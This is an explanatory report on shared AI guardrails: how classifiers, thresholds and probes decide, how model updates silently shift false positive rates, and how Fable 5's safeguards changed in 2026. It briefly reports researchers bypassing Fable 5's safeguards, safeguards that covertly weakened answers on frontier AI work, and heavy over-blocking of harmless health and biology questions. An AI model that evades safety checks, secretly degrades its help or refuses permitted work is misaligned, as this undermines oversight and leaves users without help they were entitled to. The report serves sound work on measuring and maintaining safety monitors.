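# Changing a Safety Filter That Many AI Products Share: Testing, Rollout and Governance

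## What a shared guardrail is and how it decides

A guardrail is a component outside the main AI model that checks inputs or outputs against a policy and can block, mask, reroute or log them. Companies use guardrails to keep abuse, private data and unlawful advice out of their AI products. Some build their own, while others send their traffic through a shared guardrail that a laboratory, a cloud provider or a central team runs for many products. Each application, team or customer that uses a shared guardrail is called a dependent product. An edit to the guardrail changes what every dependent product blocks and allows, including products whose owners did not ask for the edit and may not know about it.

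People also use "guardrail" more loosely. Krantz and Jonker (2025), in *What are AI guardrails?*, an explainer for IBM, count clean training data, access controls and logging as guardrails too. The narrower sense leaves these out, along with a model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests. An operator can replace a separate filter without retraining the model, so the filter can change far more often than the model.

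### Where the check sits

A guardrail can check a request before the model receives it, the answer after the model has written it, or the answer while the model is still writing. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which businesses call AI models, checks both the request and the answer. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service compares the input with all of the customer's policies in parallel. If the input breaks one, the service discards the model's work on the request and returns a message that the customer wrote in advance. If the input passes, the service checks the answer, then returns it unchanged, replaces it with the prepared message or masks the sensitive parts.

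Blocking a prompt costs the customer less than blocking an answer. When the guardrail blocks a prompt, AWS charges only for that one evaluation. When it blocks an answer, AWS charges for two evaluations and the model's inference. But a harmless-looking question can still lead to a harmful answer, and the same can happen with image generators. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI uses a monitor to check all the text and images that go into the image tool, and then the finished picture before the user sees it.

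Streaming makes the output check harder, because the user reads the answer as the model produces it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes that Bedrock offers. The default, synchronous mode holds back each chunk of text until the scan is complete, which adds a short delay. Asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones if the scan finds a problem, but by then the user may have read the start of a harmful answer. Masking does not work in asynchronous mode. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews how laboratories screen their traffic, the AI company Anthropic scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and halts generation as soon as the score crosses a threshold. OpenAI's moderation service returns scores for a streamed answer only after the model has finished it, so a developer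 who wants to check text before displaying it has to give up streaming.

Other checks run after the response, mainly to find misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic runs on its model Claude. After each response, a short added instruction prompts Claude to assess the conversation and report whether the request may be harmful and in what way, whether Claude refused, how urgently a human should look, and why. Since June 2026, this check has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. It is a borderline case of a guardrail because the model that held the conversation also judges it.

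### From policy to action

Suppose a bank's customer asks the bank's assistant how to buy a company's shares on a tip from a friend in its finance department. The bank's policy forbids help with illegal investment advice, and AWS suggests blocking such advice as one use for its guardrails. The guardrail applies the policy using a classifier, a model that gives content a score or label. Developers train classifiers on examples of what a policy allows and forbids; Anthropic generates such examples from a written "constitution" of rules. If the classifier is itself a language model, its score can be the probability of the first token in its verdict. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for local language use, computes the score this way.

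The guardrail acts when the classifier's score is at or above a set threshold. Suppose the bank's classifier returns 0.83. The guardrail stops the question if the threshold is 0.80 but lets it through to the model if the threshold is 0.90, even though the request, the policy and the classifier are the same.

A guardrail can respond to flagged content in ways other than refusal. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Amazon's guardrails can block content, mask it by replacing a name or an email address with a tag, or only detect it, which means reporting what they found and letting the content pass. A call centre that wants summaries of its calls without the callers' personal details needs masking rather than blocking. Another option is a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request.

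The action can also depend on the score and the category. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open-weight classifier, gives the example of blocking a high-confidence cyber-abuse prompt but sending a lower-confidence request for regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. OpenAI built a similar cascade to guard against biological misuse of GPT-5. A fast classifier identifies the topic, then a reasoning model decides whether the user may see the response. *Exstill* notes that such designs are efficient because the classifier that needs more compute handles only the traffic flagged by the lighter one.

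A product that blocks content based only on its moderation score can block a model's refusal, because a refusal that discusses the harmful content can set off the filter. OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy. The moderation step can also return an error instead of a score. The developer must decide in advance whether the product will then let the content through (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

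### Four ways of sharing

A laboratory may run the same classifiers across its own products, as Anthropic does with the biology classifiers in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which divert some requests from the model Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5. A cloud provider may attach a default filter to the models it hosts. Microsoft does this for OpenAI's models on Azure and sets the threshold for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity. A company may impose one filter on all its teams. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) introduced a way to do this from a single management account. A public service may score content for any developer who sends it, as OpenAI's free moderation endpoint does. Perspective API, an older service of this kind, closes after December 31, 2026, according to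 Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

These arrangements give dependent products very different amounts of control. A developer who calls a scoring service receives a score and chooses the threshold and the action. An Azure customer starts from Microsoft's settings and can reconfigure them. A team under Amazon's company-wide filter can add rules but cannot remove any, because the service enforces the company's guardrail and the team's together. A user of Fable 5 gets the boundary Anthropic set.

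The reasons for sharing a guardrail are mostly practical. A company with dozens of AI projects gets the same minimum protection in all of them, and it spends less on setup and development. Amazon promotes its central control as a way to avoid configuring each account by hand. Building a good classifier takes even more work. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology classifier, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining. Sharing spreads that expense over many products but does little to reduce the cost of running the check on every request. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier pair that screened inputs and outputs, cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to the cost of inference.

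A shared guardrail also gives the operator a single place to fix a gap. If somebody finds a new jailbreak in one product, the operator can block it in all of them. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails for this purpose. Customers lose some control as a result, because the filter may start treating their traffic differently even if they have changed nothing, and AWS advises them to keep testing. OpenAI likewise warns that developers may need to recalibrate their own policies that rely on its scores after an upgrade.

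Companies that rely on a shared guardrail often also give up knowledge of how well it works. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms looking for new images of child sexual abuse have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers. Without performance figures, a platform has little basis for setting a threshold or deciding when to bring in human reviewers. OpenAI published such figures for its own classifier in November 2026. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. A gap like this in a shared classifier affects every platform that depends on it. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect similar gaps in rival classifiers but cannot check, because the rivals publish no comparable figures.

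### Thresholds, rates and rankings

Two rates describe how a guardrail performs at a given threshold. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged, so an operator who wants to catch more harmful items has to accept more false alarms unless the classifier improves. The pair of rates at the threshold in use is called the operating point.

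For Claude Fable 5, Zhang and colleagues report an operating point with a true positive rate of 78% at a false positive rate of 1%, and a true positive rate of 94% for the highest-priority conversations. They used a stronger classifier's verdicts as the reference, so the 78% measures only agreement with that classifier.

An operator can only choose an operating point if the scores are spread out enough. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guardrail that outputs only a label with one that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning guardrail put 99.8% of its scores at practically zero or one, so moving its threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 would change almost nothing. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Operators run production guardrails at low false positive rates to avoid disrupting ordinary users, so a good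 average benchmark score matters little if the classifier performs badly at those rates.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on any threshold, so it is convenient for comparing classifiers but a poor guide to what a deployed one will do. If every score rises by 0.1, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but harmless items that were just below the threshold are now above it.

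Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on public language models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they updated the underlying language model (the backbone model) without changing the probe or threshold. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across 18 such comparisons, but in the worst one the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A team that watched only AUROC would have missed this increase.

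### One filter in two products

Even a fixed operating point has different effects across products, because the share of traffic that is harmful varies. For example, two imaginary products might each send a million requests to a guardrail with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. One is a homework helper where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and the other is an anonymous public chatbot where 1 in 50 is.

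| Per million requests | Homework helper | Anonymous chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 20,000 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 95 | 19,000 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 5,000 | 4,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 2% | about 80% |

The last row is the guardrail's precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula, in which π is the share of items that are harmful (for that study, synthetic), TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate:

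precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

When harm is rare, false flags can far outnumber correct ones. For half of the homework helper's flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, from 0.5% to just under 0.01%, with no change in its true positive rate.

A harmless user faces the same 0.5% chance of a false alarm in both products, but a flag is much more likely to be correct in the chatbot. The homework helper's staff would have to read about 5,000 flagged requests to find 95 harmful ones, and suspending accounts because of a flag would almost always punish innocent pupils. The chatbot's operator can act on flags with fair confidence and worries instead about the thousand harmful requests that the filter missed. A single shared threshold cannot suit both products, because the chatbot's operator might well want a lower one and the homework helper's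 staff a higher one or a gentler action.

A precision figure therefore means little without its base rate. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, propose that tests of defences against deepfake fraud measure precision at a stated base rate. The choice between two detectors can depend on that rate. At a prevalence of 1%, *Fusion Under Component Failure* puts the precision of a single image detector at about 57% and that of a combination of detectors at about 13%, because the combination's false positive rate is 9.4 times higher. It advises practitioners to derive thresholds from their own base rate, which for a shared guardrail means a separate calculation for each product that depends on it.

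The table also makes the guardrail look better than it may be in practice, because it gives both products the same false positive rate even though harmless traffic varies in difficulty. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally did better on such questions at equal robustness to jailbreaks, so part of the problem should shrink as classifiers improve. Meanwhile, a school and a chemistry department using the same filter could have false positive rates that differ by more than a factor of ten, and neither can infer its own rate from the provider's average.

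## What counts as a change to a guardrail

For the people who depend on a guardrail, a change is anything that could make it treat the same request or answer differently. This includes editing a blocklist or a threshold, as well as replacing a language model whose internal activity the guardrail reads, even if the guardrail's own team did nothing. A flip is an item on which the old and new versions decide differently, and counting flips is the most direct way to see how large a change was.

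### The parts that can change

An operator can edit seven parts of a guardrail. These parts act at different stages of the decision, so a measurement that detects one edit can miss another.

| Part edited | Classifier's scores | Which items it flags | What happens to a flagged item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Change after retraining | Change | Usually the same |
| Training data and weights | Change | Change | Same |
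| Threshold | Same | Change | Same |
| Hand-written rules and blocklists | Same | Change | Same |
| Logic that combines detectors | Same | Change | Same |
| Action on a flag | Same | Same | Changes |
| Products covered | Same | Change only for products that join or leave | Same |

AUROC depends only on a classifier's scores, so it cannot register an edit to the threshold, a blocklist or the action.

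An edit to the written policy tends to change how the filter treats a whole category of requests at once. Fable 5's safeguards sent requests for finding software vulnerabilities to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the successor model is allowed to handle these requests itself, although the safeguards still redirect penetration testing and exploit writing. This edit would affect security tools built on the model far more than most other products.

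Retraining has less predictable side effects, because nobody writes down what the retrained classifier will flag. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier to block a technique that Amazon researchers had used to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. New training data can also improve a classifier overall. OpenAI added 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data for an early moderation model and raised the model's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that summarises precision at every level of recall.

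A filter's threshold can change because the provider changes the default. According to Google's documentation in mid-2024, the Gemini API, through which developers call Google's models, blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm by default. Google's *Safety settings* now lists the default as "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later models. A developer who never changed the setting therefore loses the filter by moving to a newer model. The models still have built-in safeguards against severe harms such as child exploitation, and Firebase's *Understand and configure safety settings* states that developers cannot disable them.

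Hand-written rules apply to every match regardless of context. If a central team adds a drug's street name to a blocklist after an incident in a teenagers' chat app, an addiction clinic using the same filter can no longer discuss the drug by that name with its patients. An engineer can predict this by searching old traffic for the name, but the effects of retraining a classifier are much harder to predict.

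The logic that combines detectors matters because two detectors that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. Suppose each flags 0.1% of harmless requests. A guardrail that blocks when either one fires will block between 0.1% and 0.2% of harmless requests, depending on how much the two overlap. If both must fire, it will block at most 0.1% and perhaps almost none. A July 2026 blog post by Cisco, which sells such detectors, warns that compound policies need their own false positive measurement. In a follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic set each system it compared, including combinations of a probe with a separate classifier, to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary chats. It could then compare their resistance to attack without favoring systems that refused more requests overall.

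The combining logic can also change when a newer model has a different default. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes one method that uses only the probability that content is harmful and another that also uses the severity of the harm. Models older than Gemini 1.5 use the first by default and later ones the second, so content with a low probability of severe harm can pass under the first method and be blocked under the second. In a cascade, the logic includes the rule for passing a request to the next model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies a design in which a probe that uses little compute scores every request, and requests that score between two thresholds go to a language model that uses more. Moving the thresholds apart sends more requests to the language model, which increases compute use and makes more of the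 decisions depend on that model.

A guardrail can change how it handles flagged requests without changing which requests it flags. At launch, Fable 5 answered requests that its safeguards linked to frontier language model development, but the safeguards limited its effectiveness without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, Anthropic made the intervention visible. Fortune reported a day later that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff", the company said in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). A dashboard that counted flags could have shown no difference, even though a different model was now handling the flagged requests and users could see the intervention.

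Finally, a product or a user can move from one set of rules to another. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Mythos has the looser set, for vetted users. A biologist who gains access to Mythos can get a different response to the same question even though Anthropic has edited neither set. Developers can also make such a move by accident. In the forum post *Azure OpenAI Model Upgrades*, Microsoft employee ShwetaI (2025) describes switching an application from gpt-35-turbo to gpt-4o-mini, after which a prompt that had worked for months failed with a content-policy error. By ShwetaI's account, the newer model came with stricter input filtering, which wrongly flagged the prompt's capital-letter commands and rows of plus signs as an attempt to hijack the model. This is one developer's diagnosis, not official documentation, but gentler wording did clear the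 error.

### Policy changes and accuracy changes

A change to a guardrail can alter its policy, meaning what it is supposed to forbid, or how accurately it applies that policy. Either kind of change can reduce the number of blocks. Anthropic's August 2026 biology update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. This was mainly an accuracy change, since the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design but now allows more questions about symptoms and lab results. Fable 5.1 later reduced cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, by around 60%, partly through a policy change that permitted searching for vulnerabilities.

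Anthropic describes the cybersecurity result as 60% fewer false positives, which blurs the distinction between changing a policy and enforcing it more accurately. Fable 5's safeguards stopped vulnerability searches on purpose, so those blocks were correct under the old policy and became errors only when the policy changed.

A reviewer can separate the two by labelling the same requests under both policies. Suppose a new version allows 1,000 requests that the old one blocked:

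| Label under old policy | Label under new policy | Requests | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 650 | The new version corrected a mistake |
| Forbidden | Allowed | 300 | The policy changed |
| Forbidden | Forbidden | 50 | The new version misses harmful content |

The last 50 are regressions, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. If the change is reported only as 1,000 fewer blocks, they look like improvements. People who know how to test classifiers can judge the 650 corrections and 50 regressions from evidence. The other 300 need approval from someone with the authority to decide what the products should forbid, because test results cannot settle that question.

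The file that engineers edited does not reliably show what kind of change they made. The biology update began with a rewrite of the classifier's written rules, but much of the rewrite specified harmless uses that Anthropic did not want to block in the long run. An operator can also change a policy in practice without editing the written rules, for instance by relabelling the training data.

Some decisions fall between policy and accuracy. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get past. It calls this a "safety margin". Narrowing the margin means the operator accepts more risk in exchange for fewer interruptions, though the definition of harm stays the same. It should therefore be approved as a policy change, even if the only edit is to a threshold. Readers cannot tell from the 85% reduction in biology fallbacks alone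 whether the classifier improved or the operator accepted more risk. They would also need the share of harmful requests caught before and after the change. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no rate.

One release can combine several kinds of change. In 2024 OpenAI introduced a moderation model with a new underlying model, additional harm categories and recalibrated scores. A developer who saw more flags after switching to it could not have told from the count which change was responsible. Shire and Kim left successive releases of Llama Guard, an open guardrail model, out of their main comparisons of model updates because its list of hazards had changed along with its internals.

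### When the backbone model changes

Shire and Kim studied what happens when the backbone model is replaced but the guardrail itself is not changed. The replacement changes a probe's input even if the user's words, the probe and the threshold stay the same. Probes are attractive because they reuse computation the model already performs. Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the use of probes against misuse in Gemini.

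The study's 18 test cells came from 16 updates between public models, two of which were also tested on a second dataset. Shire and Kim trained each probe on up to 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set its threshold for a 1% false positive rate on a separate set of harmless prompts. They froze the probe and threshold before the update. In the table, "stricter" means that the false positive rate at least doubled, and "looser" means that it fell by at least half.

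| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 7, mostly from a base model to its instruction-tuned version | 9, mostly between instruction-tuned versions or training stages |
| Test cells | 9 | 9 |
| Stricter | 8 | 2 |
| Looser | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 6 |

The largest rise, to 15.12%, came from replacing the base model Mistral-7B v0.1 with its instruction-tuned version. The probe still worked, but at a much stricter operating point, and it caught 79.1% of harmful prompts, up from 39.6%. Moving from version 0.1 to 0.2 of the instruction-tuned model had the opposite effect, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC barely moved in either case, so an operator could not have used it to distinguish the two changes.

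Normal curves show how this can happen. Let the scores of harmless prompts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let harmful prompts have the same spread around a mean of 3. A threshold T of 2.33 then flags 1% of the harmless prompts. If an update gives the harmless scores a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the new false positive rate is

FPR = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. If every score rises by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new harmless mean, and about 3.4% of harmless prompts reach it.

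| | Before the update | All scores rise by 0.5 | All scores fall by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.24% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 88% | 57% |
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

AUROC stays the same because harmful and harmless scores move together. A change in spread also affects the false positive rate, which reaches about 6.4% if the harmless scores rise by half a standard deviation and their spread grows by a fifth.

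Real updates fit this description fairly well. For the second phase, Shire and Kim recorded predictions in advance for 63 combinations of update and model layer. In 90.5% of them, the change in the mean and spread of the harmless scores accounted for the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. Among the 22 combinations whose rate changed by more than that factor, the figure was 77.3%. The change in the mean alone accounted for fewer combinations in both groups.

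Operators can use the same arithmetic to check an update without new labels. They run the stored harmless prompts through the updated model, put the new mean and spread into the formula and compare the estimated false positive rate with the old one. Across 156 combinations from the first phase, this check flagged 91.8% of those whose rate had doubled or halved and cleared 89.8% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the doubled or halved cases. Counting how many stored prompts now reach the threshold worked about as well as the formula. A general statistical test for any shift in the scores flagged slightly more of the doubled or halved cases, but it also flagged nearly half of the others.

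The repair takes just as little effort. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cells. This does not guarantee the old level of detection. In the worst Mistral case, the repaired probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, against 39.6% before the update. The stored prompts must also come from the population on which the operator set the original threshold, which is awkward for a guardrail that serves many products.

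Shire and Kim caution against generalising too far from their counts. Both the type of update and the format of the prompts changed between the phases, so it is unclear which explains why one phase had eight stricter cells and the other only two. They recorded no rule for choosing the first-phase updates, and they set the cut-offs for "stricter" and "looser" after seeing the first scores. Several updates changed the model's configuration or prompt template as well as its weights. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, they trained the probes on two safety datasets, and only one cell became looser. The direction of the change can also depend on how the probe reads a prompt. When they used only the last position instead of averaging over the user's words, none of the second-phase cells became stricter and two more became looser. The study therefore supports measuring again after each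 update, but gives little basis for predicting which way a particular update will move the threshold.

Other studies of probes seem to disagree because they measured different things. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, moved probes from four base models to their instruction-tuned successors and to reasoning models trained on another model's outputs. AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053, and Tsatsos concludes that the probes are reusable. But the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous concurrent paper that set its threshold for 5% false positives. Its results, like theirs, showed that rankings were preserved while the threshold drifted.

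Findings differ on whether rankings always survive. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two models after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and after light fine-tuning. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of the quantisation tests but in 43% to 54% of the fine-tuning tests. Probes for private data were affected most. Shire and Kim saw much smaller falls in their fine-tuning runs and could not say whether the model, the data, the task or the amount of training explained the gap. They found that fine-tuning on safety data moved the threshold more than fine-tuning on general instructions, so an update meant to make a model safer may be particularly disruptive to its guardrail.

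Duan's remedy was to map the new model's activity back onto the old model's, and it repaired all 111 degraded cases in a targeted test. However, Duan judged success by AUROC. When Shire and Kim tried two versions of the remedy, the false positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every first-phase cell with one version and in six of nine with the other. Bakker and Louizos take a different approach in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). Their probes represent each input by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples. These probes retain more of their performance after updates than standard probes do, but they occasionally fail to transfer to another model even when that model still encodes the property of interest.

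Simulated updates may be a poor substitute for real ones. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues disturbed a safety classifier's inputs by about one degree. Its AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. In Tsatsos's tests, real updates rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees but barely harmed the ranking. The two angles measure different things, but the contrast suggests that the size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm unless its direction is also known.

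### Is a retrained classifier a minor fix?

An operator might retrain a classifier on recent attacks without changing the policy, the threshold or the action. Under semantic versioning, this looks like a change to the last number, which marks fixes that should break nothing. There is a reasonable case for treating it that way, because the guardrail forbids nothing new and attackers change their methods so often that a slow approval for every retraining would leave it out of date.

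But retraining usually changes the scores, so the thresholds that dependent products have set may no longer mean the same thing. Cisco gives the example of a customer who chose to block about 1 in 1,000 harmless requests and whose filter, after a retraining, silently blocks 1 in 200. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes giving the scores a fixed meaning. After each retraining, the operator runs harmless traffic through the new classifier and rescales its output so that a threshold of 0.5 always flags 0.1% of that traffic and a threshold of 0.3 always flags 1%. On a public set of card transactions, the actual rates were within 2.3% of their targets, in relative terms, for targets between 0.1% and 10%. Card fraud is very different from chat, and the method assumes that harmless traffic stays much the same between calibration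 and use. A product with unusual traffic would still get a different rate from the stated one.

Even perfect calibration keeps only the total number of flagged requests the same, so the new version can still flag different ones. Suppose the old and new versions each flag 1,000 of the same million harmless requests, but only 400 of the flags overlap. Both have a false positive rate of 0.1%, yet the new version blocks 600 requests that the old one allowed and allows 600 that the old one blocked. If most of the newly blocked requests come from one hospital, that hospital has a serious regression that doesn't show up in the overall rate.

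Retraining a classifier under an unchanged policy is a minor fix only if measurements show that error rates hold at the thresholds products use and that changed decisions are not concentrated in one product or one kind of request. Until the operator has checked both, the retraining is a change of unknown size. The same is true of a backbone update that the guardrail's team did not schedule.

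## How one change affects different products

Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards four times in the twelve weeks after releasing the model in June 2026. The model runs in Claude.ai, the company's chat service; Cowork, an assistant for office work; Claude Code; and the Claude Platform, which outside developers use to build their own products. A change that greatly affected one of these products could have little effect on another.

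### June: almost all biology blocked

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 with a classifier that sent almost all biology queries to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that at least one safeguard triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers every topic and every kind of user, so it is a poor guide to how often safeguards trigger in any one product.

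Consumer health questions triggered the safeguards far more often. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 such questions into Claude's web interface between June 9 and 12. The classifier diverted 243 of them (48.6%), and the safeguards cut off another 21 answers partway through. The researchers are more concerned about the cut-off answers, because the reader may never see the qualification that usually follows.

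Both figures can be right. If health questions made up 2% of all sessions and half of them fell back, they would add only one percentage point to the average.

The rate also varied within medicine. The classifier diverted 32 of 36 questions about cancer but only 5 of 19 about mental health. It diverted 21 of the 22 questions containing the word "survive", but only 1 of 55 about diagnosis or treatment. It diverted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?", while the same question about high blood pressure got a full answer. A cancer charity's chatbot would therefore have lost access to Fable 5 for most of its questions, while a counselling app would have kept it for most.

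The samples for individual specialties are too small to rank the specialties reliably. Adiniaev and colleagues used the first 500 questions from a longer alphabetical list, although reweighting the results to match the whole list barely changed the total. Nobody independently checked that every question was harmless, and the study did not record what Opus answered. It measures how often people lost access to the stronger model, which is a smaller harm than getting no answer.

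Results for school biology were even worse in a small test run through Claude Code. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that the safeguards blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 virology questions. They blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. With 15 questions per subject, chance could explain the difference between biology and virology, but not the difference between biology and mathematics.

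Users complained immediately. An immunologist wrote that the classifier treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic had expected this. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help somebody develop a biological weapon, and such a person can disguise the work as ordinary research. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to stop. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody. This is a good argument from the perspective of a programmer or a lawyer, who got the model early with little disruption. The broad filter mainly disrupted people with biology questions,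 and Anthropic did not say in its announcements how many dangerous requests it stopped.

### Making the hidden safeguards visible

Fable 5 launched with safeguards that secretly weakened its help with frontier AI development. Anthropic expected them to affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on most customers was negligible, but AI researchers could no longer trust the answers they got. A day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguards visible.

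Anthropic warned that, after the reversal, keeping the safeguard robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved, because people can more easily work around a safeguard they can see. The affected researchers learned when a restriction applied to them, but developers doing similar, permitted work could expect more interruptions, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

Making the limits visible did not change the policy itself, which some critics had attacked from the start. Before the reversal, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while hindering others (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

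### July: a new classifier for code

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases.

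That percentage describes one technique, not the share of all dangerous cybersecurity requests that the classifier catches. The technique may not have been very dangerous. Weaker models that Anthropic tested, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The company regarded the work as routine defence within its deliberate safety margin, but it still blocked the technique, working closely with the government that had imposed the controls.

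Programmers got more false alarms as a result, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. According to it-daily's *False Positives*, developers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed particularly affected, and words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a project's files could set off the safeguards. "Unsafe" is a standard keyword in Rust, so programmers cannot always avoid it. Someone using Claude.ai to plan lessons would probably not have noticed a difference.

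### August: one cut, four results

The August biology update had the opposite effect. Anthropic's rewritten rules and retrained classifier let through far more everyday questions about health and school biology. Questions on professional topics such as virology still went to a less capable model, which by August was Opus 5.

In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Total fallbacks, which include those triggered for other reasons such as cybersecurity, reportedly fell by 67% on Claude.ai, 55% in Cowork, 17% in Claude Code and 7% on the developer platform. The main text of Anthropic's announcement includes only the 85% figure, so what follows depends on the other four figures being right.

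They allow an estimate of how much biology contributed to each product's fallbacks before the update. If biology caused a share *b* of the fallbacks and the update removed 85% of those, then

fall in total fallbacks = 0.85 × *b*

so *b* is the reported fall divided by 0.85. For Claude.ai, this gives 0.67 / 0.85, or about 79%.

| Product | Reported fall in all fallbacks | Implied biology share before | Fallbacks left out of every 100 | Biology fallbacks among those left |
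|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 33 | 12 |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 45 | 10 |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 83 | 3 |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% | 93 | 1 |

The estimate is based on the assumptions that the update cut biology fallbacks by the same 85% in every product and that fallbacks from all other causes did not change.

The first assumption is doubtful because the update mainly helped with everyday questions, while professional biology stayed blocked, and a developer platform may well carry more professional biology than a chat service does. If the update removed only half of the platform's biology fallbacks, biology's share of its fallbacks before the update would have been 14% instead of 8%. But even if the update removed every biology fallback on Claude.ai, biology must have caused at least 67% of fallbacks there, as long as the other causes did not change. Claude Code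 could have had the same share only if the update removed just a quarter or so of its biology fallbacks. The ranking of Claude.ai above Claude Code is therefore much more certain than the exact shares.

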